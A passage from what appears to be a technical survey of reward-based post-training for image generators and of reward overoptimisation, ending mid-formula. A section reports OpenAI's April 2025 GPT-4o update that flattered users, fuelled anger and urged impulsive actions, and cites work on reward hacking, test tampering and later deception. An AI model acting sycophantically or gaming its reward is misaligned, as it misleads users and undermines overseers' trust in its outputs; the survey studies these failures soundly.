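DenseGRPO and the method of Savani and colleagues both reward each step for how much it improves the expected result. To estimate that result, they finish the picture from each noisy image without adding more randomness, then score the finished picture. Suppose the scores from four successive points are 0.60, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.90. The three steps between them earn 0.15, −0.05 and 0.20. Training then discourages the middle step even if the final image is one of the best in its group. The three rewards add up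 to the total improvement of 0.30, so training still favours a high final score.

The method of Savani and colleagues takes extra computation because it finishes each picture in five larger steps. An image with 10 denoising steps could need up to 50 extra runs of the network, plus a reward score for each finished picture. They consider this extra computation small, since the estimates can run in parallel. They report that their method learned faster than Flow-GRPO and reached a higher final reward. On 256 GenEval prompts, they found that early steps changed the reward most.

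Deng and colleagues also used the step rewards to examine the noise setting, *a*. When *a* was 0.7 at every step, nearly all the late steps lowered the reward, which suggests that the sampler was adding too much noise then. DenseGRPO therefore sets a separate noise level for each step. Savani and colleagues instead changed the sampling rule to produce cleaner images, because reward models are trained on clean images and may score noisy ones inaccurately.

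TempFlow-GRPO, from 2025, assigns credit more simply. It keeps the final image's reward but weights the updates by noise level, using a hand-designed schedule. It also splits paths at selected steps and compares the resulting images to estimate how much the choice at each of those steps mattered.

### Cheaper sampling

These methods take a lot of compute because they generate groups of images, which is why DanceGRPO took far longer to train than the gradient methods in the SRPO comparison.

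BranchGRPO saves computation by letting the images in a group share their early denoising steps. Generating eight images separately, with 10 steps each, takes 80 steps. If the images instead share one path for four steps, then split into two, four and eight branches with two steps at each stage, they take 4 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 32 steps. Branching also makes it easier to assign credit, because any difference between two images that share a path must arise after they split. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) reports that BranchGRPO improved alignment scores by 16% over DanceGRPO and reduced training time by 55%. A variant that branches only at critical steps was 4.7 times faster.

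Sharing can help only so much, because images that split late have the same layout, and comparing them gives the generator little information about composition.

MixGRPO saves computation by adding noise only within a short window of steps, which moves as training proceeds. Steps outside the window follow the ordinary ODE and need no training update. G²RPO adds noise at only one randomly chosen step per round, so any difference in reward must come from that step.

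### Comparing the variants

Many of these methods report results on the same generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) collected the published figures in October 2026. The table also includes SuperFlow and GRPO-Guard. SuperFlow generates more images for prompts whose rewards vary widely and fewer for prompts whose images all score about the same. GRPO-Guard corrects a bias that stops clipping from working properly on images with above-average rewards.

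| Method | Training steps | GenEval | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Flow-GRPO | 5,600 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | 3,800 | 0.97 | – |
| GRPO-Guard | 1,860 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| SuperFlow | 1,846 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

SuperFlow appears to be the worst of the four, but its developers trained it for only about a third as many steps as Flow-GRPO's final run. They wanted to compare the two methods after equal training, so their result does not show how high SuperFlow would eventually score. GRPO-Guard's figures also come from a comparison at matched step counts. Nahim and colleagues warn that the numbers come from separate papers and that nobody reproduced them under identical conditions.

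Comparing methods at equal step counts can still be unfair, because the number of images and the amount of computation per training step can differ. SuperFlow varies the number of images per prompt, and DenseGRPO runs the network many extra times for each image. GPU-hours on the same hardware would be a better measure of training compute.

TempFlow-GRPO scored two points higher on GenEval than Flow-GRPO with about a third fewer steps, which suggests that it learns faster. But such a small difference between separate papers is weak evidence that the final model is better, especially when both scores are close to the maximum.

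## How can an image generator be trained without tracking its denoising steps?

DDPO and Flow-GRPO have to save every noisy image produced during denoising and compute a probability for each step. They also need a sampler that adds fresh noise, so they can't use the faster deterministic ones. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, attribute Flow-GRPO's heavy memory use and slow training to storing these images.

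Another family of methods needs only the finished image. The training program adds noise to the image and measures how well the generator removes it, as in pretraining. A generator tends to be better at restoring images it is likely to produce. More precisely, its squared error, averaged over noise levels with suitable weights, gives a lower bound on the log probability of the image. These methods can therefore use the error in place of the probability, which is too hard to compute.

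### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and colleagues used this idea to adapt DPO to image generators. DPO uses the ratio of each output's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model. According to Lai and colleagues, computing this along a whole denoising path would take 100 to 1,000 step probabilities for each image under each model.

Diffusion-DPO gets around this in two moves. Nobody knows which path the generator would have taken to a given image, so the method substitutes noisy versions made by adding noise to the finished image. It then picks one random noise level per pair instead of summing over all of them. Jensen's inequality justifies the second move: −log sigmoid is a convex function, so the average of the single-step losses is never smaller than the loss on the average, and pushing down the first also pushes down a ceiling on the second. The result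 is

loss = −log sigmoid( −B · [ (e_w − e_w,ref) − (e_l − e_l,ref) ] ).

Here e_w and e_l are the generator's squared errors on the preferred and rejected images, and the errors marked "ref" are the reference model's. B combines DPO's β with the number of steps and a weight for the noise level.

Suppose B is 100 and the reference model's error is 0.50 on both images. At the start, the generator's errors are also 0.50, so the predicted chance that the preferred image wins is 50%. If training lowers the error on the preferred image to 0.48 and raises the error on the other to 0.51, the number inside the sigmoid is 3 and the prediction rises to 95%.

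But errors of 0.52 and 0.55 would also give 3. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the generator gets worse at both images. *Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) shows that the error on preferred images can keep rising during training, and the pictures become increasingly oversaturated and distorted.

### Results on SDXL

The best-known Diffusion-DPO model is SDXL fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic v2, excluding the roughly 12% of comparisons that ended in a tie. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) used three sets of prompts to score SDXL before and after this training. The PickScores below use the same scale as earlier tables.

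| Test prompts | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 22.03 → 22.56 | 0.51 → 0.76 | 5.99 → 5.99 |
| HPSv2 | 22.71 → 23.14 | 0.67 → 0.96 | 6.11 → 6.15 |
| PartiPrompts | 22.49 → 22.86 | 0.60 → 0.95 | 5.76 → 5.79 |

A PickScore lead of 0.37 to 0.53 corresponds to a predicted win rate of 59% to 63%, which is a modest improvement. PickScore was trained on an earlier version of the same dataset, so it probably reflects the same preferences. The rise in ImageReward is better evidence because its training data came from different people, though both scores are model predictions, not human votes.

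### Fixed pairs and a changing model

Diffusion-DPO generates no images during training, which makes it cheap, but it shares DPO's weakness that fixed pairs give no feedback on new mistakes.

*InPO* (2025) observes that the images in Pick-a-Pic, which mostly came from older generators, are worse than SDXL's own. Training SDXL to imitate them is therefore risky. In *ToPO* (2026), training SDXL only on the winning images lowered its PickScore from 21.87 to 21.48, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 22.26. The 2025 comparison found a small gain from imitating winners, so the harm is not certain. Diffusion-DPO works better with poor images, presumably because it learns from the difference between two images instead of copying either.

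One remedy is to make new pairs during training. *Aesthetic Post-Training Diffusion Models from Generic Preferences with Step-by-step Preference Optimization* (2024) uses 4,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic without the accompanying images. The generator produces new candidates, and a preference model sorts them into winners and losers. But when a model already scores the images, there is little reason to reduce those scores to pairs.

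### DiffusionNFT

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, kept the scores. The letters NFT stand for "negative-aware fine-tuning", because the method learns from bad images as well as good ones. Each round goes as follows:

1. Generate a group of images for each prompt, with any sampler, and keep only the finished images.
2. Score them and turn each score into a weight r between 0 and 1.
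3. Add noise to each image. Because the program knows the noise, it also knows the correct velocity v.
4. Update the generator using the loss below.
5. Move the copy that generates the images part of the way towards the updated generator.

The weight is r = 0.5 + 0.5 · (score − group mean) / Z, where Z sets the scale and the program limits the fraction to between −1 and 1. If the group mean is 0.6 and Z is 0.25, an image that scores 0.8 gets a weight of 0.9, and one that scores 0.4 gets 0.1.

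The loss is

r · |v⁺ − v|² + (1 − r) · |v⁻ − v|²,

with v⁺ = (1 − β) · v_old + β · v_new and v⁻ = (1 + β) · v_old − β · v_new.

Here v_old is the prediction of the copy that generated the images, and v_new is the prediction of the generator being trained. This β sets the step size and is unrelated to the KL penalty. When v_new changes, the first blend moves in the same direction and the second moves in the opposite direction.

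Take one pixel, with β at 1, an old prediction of 0.50 and a correct velocity of 0.60. For the image with a weight of 0.9, the loss is 0.9 · (v_new − 0.60)² + 0.1 · (0.40 − v_new)², which is lowest when v_new is 0.58. Training pulls the prediction towards the velocity that leads to this image. For the image with a weight of 0.1, the minimum is at 0.42, so training pushes the prediction away by the same amount. An average image, with a weight of 0.5, leaves it at 0.50. In general the best new prediction is

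v_old + (2r − 1) · (v − v_old) / β,

so a smaller β means a larger move. Zheng and colleagues used 1 for stability and 0.1 when they wanted the reward to rise faster.

Without the half of the loss that handles bad images, rewards collapsed almost at once. In step 5, copying the new generator outright after every round gave quick early progress and then a breakdown, while changing the copy only slightly each round kept training stable but very slow. Theslow setting is close to training on fixed data, so the experiment is fairly direct evidence that fresh images help.

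### What DiffusionNFT gained

DiffusionNFT raised the GenEval accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 training steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 steps to reach 0.95. Across four rewards, Zheng and colleagues found that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO in elapsed time.

The starting score of 0.24 makes the gain look larger than it is, because Zheng and colleagues switched off classifier-free guidance. Users normally run this generator with guidance, which makes one prediction with the prompt and another without it at every step, then amplifies the difference. With guidance, the model scores 0.63 before this training, so part of the training went into recovering what guidance already provided. The training still has a practical benefit, because the model no longer needs the second prediction.

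The team also trained a single model on five rewards: GenEval, text rendering, PickScore, CLIP score and HPSv2.1. They compared it with three Flow-GRPO models, each trained on one reward. None of these models was trained on ImageReward.

| Model | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | −0.58 |
| Untrained, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 0.85 |
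| Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 1.06 |
| Flow-GRPO on text rendering | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 0.95 |
| Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 1.49 |

One model can evidently learn several rewards without doing much worse on any of them. The table is weaker evidence of which algorithm is better, because a Flow-GRPO model trained on all five rewards might also have done well. Flow-GRPO's PickScore model got worse on GenEval, but GenEval was not part of its reward.

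Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) have since used the method to train two other generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4, in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*.

Adding noise afterwards also lets a developer choose which noise levels to train on. Zheng and colleagues found that training was more stable when they gave noisier versions more weight, and collapsed when they did the opposite. At larger scale, Alibaba's Qwen team similarly found that training at all 40 noise levels led to reward hacking within a few iterations, so they used a subset, mostly from the noisy end, where the layout takes shape (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*).

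### GDRO: fixed data with scores

Generating new images during training takes a lot of compute. To avoid this, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GDRO*, generated 16 images per prompt in advance, scored them once, and used the scores to train on groups of six.

GDRO uses the scores in a group of images to give each image a target probability of being the best. With the team's settings, two images that score 0.9 and 0.8 get targets of 88% and 12%, whereas DPO would treat the first as the winner however small its lead. The method computes a second set of probabilities from the denoising errors, as in Diffusion-DPO, and training moves these toward the targets. It then removes the top image and repeats the comparison among the rest. The researchers noticed that the generator was getting worse at denoising even the best image, as also happens with Diffusion-DPO, so they added a term to limit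 that error.

Each method was run on FLUX.1-dev, once with text rendering as the reward and once with GenEval. The table compares checkpoints with nearly equal scores, except for DPO, which never reached a comparable score.

| Method | Text accuracy | GPU-hours | GenEval | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.58 | – | 0.62 | – |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.87 | 59.7 | 0.85 | 250.3 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.87 | 74.7 | 0.85 | 294.5 |
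| DPO, near collapse | 0.82 | – | 0.65 | – |
| GDRO | 0.87 | 29.6 | 0.85 | 68.4 |

GDRO was two to four times faster than Flow-GRPO, but it trained on images that had to be generated in advance, 800,000 of them for GenEval. Flow-GRPO probably generated about 390,000 to reach the same score, if each of its 680 steps used 576 new images. If the GPU-hours leave out the time spent generating GDRO's images, the saving on a single run could be much smaller or disappear. The saving would return if a developer reused the stored images to try different settings.

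Group size is a more likely cause of DPO's collapse than fixed data. GDRO also used fixed data, and it was stable with groups of four, six or eight but became unstable with groups of two.

In a small user study, 21 people looked at images for 20 text-rendering prompts and picked the best of four. On general quality, GDRO's images got 34% of the votes, the untrained generator's got 33%, and those of the Flow-GRPO model with the same text accuracy got 18%. So GDRO improved the text with little visible loss of quality, at least on these prompts. But it still can't explore, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. If none of the stored images has what the reward measures, training has nothing to reinforce.

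| | Diffusion-DPO | GDRO | DiffusionNFT | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | fixed preference pairs | fixed groups of scored images | new scored images | new scored images with their denoising paths |
| Generates images during training | no | no | yes | yes |
| Needs a sampler that adds noise | no | no | no | yes |

### Tests under matched conditions

Choi and colleagues tried to find out why the finished-image methods are faster. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with four different loss functions, in each case using a deterministic sampler and replacing probability with denoising error. The final scores were between 0.94 and 0.96, so the choice of loss made little difference. Their preferred version reached 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours. They reported that this was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT. By those figures, DiffusionNFT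 was about 2.3 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, below the range its developers reported.

They credit the speed mainly to denoising error, but in their results the sampler seems to matter at least as much. With denoising error and a sampler that adds noise, training was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Switching to a deterministic sampler, which makes a usable image in 10 steps instead of 40, raised that to 4.68 times. The main benefit of the finished-image approach is therefore that images can be generated quickly during training.

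The advantage of not tracking denoising steps should shrink for generators that need only a few. *FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapted Flow-GRPO, DiffusionNFT, ReFL and other methods to a few-step generator and ran them in one codebase. Reward gradients worked best wherever the reward was differentiable and its gradient was practical to compute. For other rewards, methods like DiffusionNFT generally reached high scores in relatively few rounds, though each round sometimes took more computation.

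Faster training may reduce the variety of the images. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) compared models that had all reached about 0.95 on GenEval. On one measure of image variety, Flow-GRPO scored 0.224, DiffusionNFT 0.151, and AWM, which weights the ordinary pretraining loss by each image's advantage, 0.124. The models came from separate training runs, and some of the gap may be due to Flow-GRPO's KL penalty, which its developers had already found to preserve variety.

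## When does the reward go up while quality goes down?

Training against a reward usually improves a model's outputs at first and harms them later. The reward model's score rises throughout, so it can't show when the harm begins. Detecting that point requires a second, more trustworthy measure of quality, but having people rate outputs at every stage of training would take far too many labels.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They then trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

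The gold score rose and then fell. Its path depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

The original model's score is set to zero. A larger α makes quality rise faster, and a larger β makes it start to fall sooner. Both numbers depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

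### A worked example

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) under the best-of-n formula and at d = e^(α/β − 1) under the reinforcement learning formula. To show the shapes of the curves, the table uses invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence | Samples for best-of-n | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
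|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.14 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.29 |
| 55 | – | – | 1.48 |
| 100 | – | – | 1.39 |
| 225 | – | – | 0.88 |

In this example, quality peaks when best-of-n uses about 147 samples, and the whole gain is gone by 24 million. The proxy score would still be climbing, since in the experiments it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence before quality peaks, so a limit that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

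Quality can fall while the proxy score rises only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the outputs the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. Random error alone can't cause a fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, quality still rises, on average by half as much as the proxy score.

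One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 sampled answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. The gold model makes mistakes too, so these experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

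Larger proxy reward models and more training data both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### Training without a reward model

DPO can show the same rise and fall, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL constraint, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

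Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference model. With loose constraints, many runs performed best after a quarter of the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d did about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

The likely reason is that preference pairs leave the policy under-constrained. DPO's loss depends only on the probabilities of answers in the dataset, and many policies can fit those answers equally well but behave differently on others. IPO's loss instead targets a fixed gap between the two answers in a pair, so widening the gap beyond that target doesn't lower the loss. IPO was less prone to the problem, and the largest IPO model showed little or no decline.

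The usual training statistics did not predict the drop in quality. A DPO model's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no relation to its win rate. Penalising length didn't solve the problem, so the models were not just becoming wordier.

### Using several reward models

If five reward models make different mistakes, an answer that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this in a setup like Gao and colleagues', with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a penalty for disagreement:

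reward = mean − λ · variance.

Suppose five reward models score answer A at 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, and all five score answer B at 0.38. A has the higher mean, 0.40, because one model gave it 0.9. B ranks higher if we use the lowest score, since A's lowest is 0.2. B also ranks higher if we subtract λ times the variance from the mean. A's variance is 0.068, so with λ at 0.5 its penalised score is 0.37, while B's remains 0.38 because its scores don't vary.

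In some runs, the team also reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With best-of-n, quality did not decline under the two cautious rules at up to 12,500 samples, with or without reversed labels. It did decline under the plain mean when labels were reversed.

The decline was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious ensemble rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. However, an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share, and five models trained on the same labels from the same starting network probably share many.

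### GPT-4o's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

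OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

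OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the user trial. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials look good.

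OpenAI did not publish results from training with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the problem it caused. A better judge would have noticed the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but in OpenAI's user trial the judges were real users, and their immediate reactions were favourable. The trial had the same flaw as the reward, because both measured whether people liked an answer when they read it. DeepSeek had a better test when it trained R1 against a helpfulness model, because it could see from falling scores on programming problems when to stop.

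In their 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues treat sycophancy as one of the milder forms of reward hacking. They group it with wordiness, as a surface feature that tends to earn high scores, and place tampering with the tests or tools that produce the score at the severe end. They also cite evidence that models trained on apparently harmless shortcuts can later behave deceptively in other tasks. OpenAI's account contains no sign of this in GPT-4o, and a reward for pleasing people is enough to explain that model's behaviour.

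### Image generators without a KL penalty

Image generators offer a cleaner test, because a reward such as GenEval measures little besides whether the right objects are in the picture. Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, their reinforcement learning method, with and without a KL penalty. The task score in the table is the reward used in training. DeQA, which rates visible flaws, and ImageReward were not used in training.

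| Training reward | KL penalty | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text rendering | no | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text rendering | yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The two GenEval models have the same reward, but the one trained without the penalty makes much worse pictures, a difference that GenEval doesn't measure.

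With PickScore as the reward, leaving out the penalty hardly changed the quality scores, perhaps because those scores overlap with PickScore. But the images converged on a single style, and different random starts gave nearly identical pictures. Liu and colleagues show this with examples but do not measure it. This loss of variety is expected from the objective, because without a penalty the best policy for any prompt is to produce the highest-scoring image every time, even if thousands of others score almost as well. Scoring images one at a time can't reveal the loss, since near-identical images can each score well.

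Studies disagree on whether a KL penalty does more than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect. For a given distance from the original model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, although they warned that this might depend on their training settings. Liu and colleagues found that, given longer training, penalised models reached about the same reward as unpenalised ones and produced better images. The results may differ because the studies used different rewards. Many images satisfy GenEval's detector, both ugly and attractive, and the penalty keeps the model closer to those that resemble its original output. Fewer ugly images score well under a reward model trained on overall preferences, so the penalty makes less difference to quality.

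### Each reward leaves its own marks

Hong and colleagues found that their Janus-Pro models drew distorted objects under every reward, and that each reward also caused its own faults. Training with Human Preference Score (HPS) made pictures vivid and oversaturated and weakened their match to the prompt. Training with either an object detector or a model that judges whether an image fits its prompt led to plainer scenes with the object in the middle, and lowered scores for attractiveness. Training with HPS and the detector together reduced these effects but did not remove them.

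The structural errors that appeared with every reward included misshapen tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why no reward prevented them, the team collected 202 pairs of images, one clean and one with such an error, and checked which image each scorer preferred. A tie counted as half a correct answer.

| Scorer | Preferred the clean image | Tied | Preferred the flawed image | Accuracy |
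|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS performed close to chance, and the aesthetic score favoured the flawed images. The detector usually gave both images the same score, since a distorted racket is still recognisable as a racket. DeQA's result also makes the Flow-GRPO table less reassuring. A DeQA score of 4.01 suggests that the penalised model's images are not blurred or noisy, but it is little evidence that they are free of extra limbs.

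The team's own remedy, ArtifactReward, is the probability that an off-the-shelf vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. If any of those images were also in the test pairs, the 80% figure would be too high.

A better test is to add ArtifactReward to the training. The table shows results for Janus-Pro models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o grades the images.

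| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 1B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.379 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.612 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.661 | 0.547 | 0.582 |

HPS training raised the smaller model's realism score, even though its images were oversaturated and contained structural errors. A weak generator may therefore improve overall while picking up new faults. The larger model started with more realistic images, and HPS training made them less realistic. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism for both models but lowered aesthetics somewhat, which would be expected if part of HPS's aesthetic gain came from exaggerated colour. Another AI model assigned these scores, so they don't establish what people would prefer.

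### When tiny differences drive training

With GRPO, the reward can go up while quality goes down partly because the method divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes tiny differences between scores count as much as large ones.

Suppose four images are equally good, but the reward model has a slight bias towards dark pictures. It gives the dark one 0.302 and the others 0.300. The mean is 0.3005 and the standard deviation is 0.00087, so the dark image gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the dark image had scored 0.9 and the rest 0.3. A bias too small to matter in any single comparison therefore pushes the generator towards dark images as strongly as a large bias would, on every prompt where the images would otherwise score the same.

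In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of drift with the image generator FLUX.1-dev. Training on UnifiedReward scores gradually made its pictures unnaturally dark. Training on HPSv2 scores made them severely oversaturated after about 160 steps, while the reward kept rising.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A judge model, UnifiedReward-Think, directly compares every pair of images in a group. Each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and GRPO normalises these win rates as usual.

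The advantages therefore don't shrink when the images are close in quality. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The method relies on getting the order right more often, since comparing two similar images is easier than giving each a precise score. Win rates also limit the influence of one extreme score. In a group of eight, an outlier can have an advantage of 2.65 under ordinary scoring, but the top image in a consistent ranking gets only 1.53.

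The team tested the models on GenEval and on its own UniGenBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro checks images for specific details in the prompt. One version converted ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates, which separates the effect of using win rates from the effect of using a better judge.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 6.13 |
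| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.5 | 70.5 | 6.52 |

Switching to win rates added less than a point on each benchmark, while the judge's direct comparisons added another 5.1 points on UniGenBench and 2.4 on GenEval, so most of the measured gain came from the judge. The team reports that win rates alone did much to prevent the dark drift, but the evidence is mainly example images. The aesthetic score rose even under HPSv2 training, so it did not reflect the oversaturation.

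Comparing every pair takes more computation. In a timing test, it increased the time spent calculating rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per group, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

### Penalising only suspicious images

A KL penalty on every image protects quality but slows learning, because it also penalizes images whose rewards reflect real quality. *GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) applies the penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose rewards seem least reliable.

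The method finds these images by comparing each image's rank under the training reward with its rank under two other scorers, ImageReward and the aesthetic score. Suppose an image beats 95% of its batch on text accuracy but only 30% on ImageReward and 20% on aesthetics. It averages 25% on the other two, and the 70-point gap marks it as suspicious. The method uses the other scorers only to choose which images to penalise. When the team instead added their scores to the reward, text accuracy improved much more slowly.

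GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy, so that the penalty doesn't keep the generator close to an older, worse model.

To encourage variety, GARDO measures how far each image is from its nearest neighbour in the group, using features from DINOv3, a vision network. It then multiplies each positive advantage by that image's distance. For example, if two images both have an advantage of 1.5 but their distances are 0.4 and 0.1, their new advantages are 0.6 and 0.15, so the more unusual image is reinforced four times as strongly. GARDO doesn't change negative advantages, because otherwise the generator could be rewarded for images that are unusual only because they are bad.

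He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps. They did not use HPSv3 in training. For the two middle rows, they also stopped dividing by the standard deviation.

| Method | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty, no division | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
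| GRPO, KL penalty on every image, no division | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO matched the unpenalised model's GenEval score and lost far less quality, though its HPSv3 score was still below the original generator's. The ordinary penalty preserved quality best but reached only 0.81 on GenEval. Liu and colleagues reached 0.95 with a penalty by training longer, so GARDO's main advantage may be speed.

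Leaving out the division barely helped with the GenEval reward. That reward comes from a detector and changes in clear steps, so there is little noise for the division to magnify. Leaving it out may matter more with preference models.

The diversity result needs some caution because the test uses the same DINOv3 features that the training rewarded. An image can differ from its neighbours in those features without giving a user a more useful choice. The diversity step also raised HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27, so by that measure the extra variety did not come from worse images. With text rendering as the reward, unpenalised training lowered diversity from 21.84 to 18.15, while GARDO kept it at 21.60 with almost the same text accuracy.

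## Did the image generator learn new skills or only become more consistent?

Flow-GRPO training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, and the model drew a correct picture on the first attempt far more often. But the score does not show whether it can now draw things it could not draw before. Even without this training, the model succeeds on most prompts if it gets enough attempts, so the training may only have made those successes more frequent.

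Researchers separate these two kinds of gain with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. To estimate it for a prompt, they draw n samples, count the m correct ones and compute

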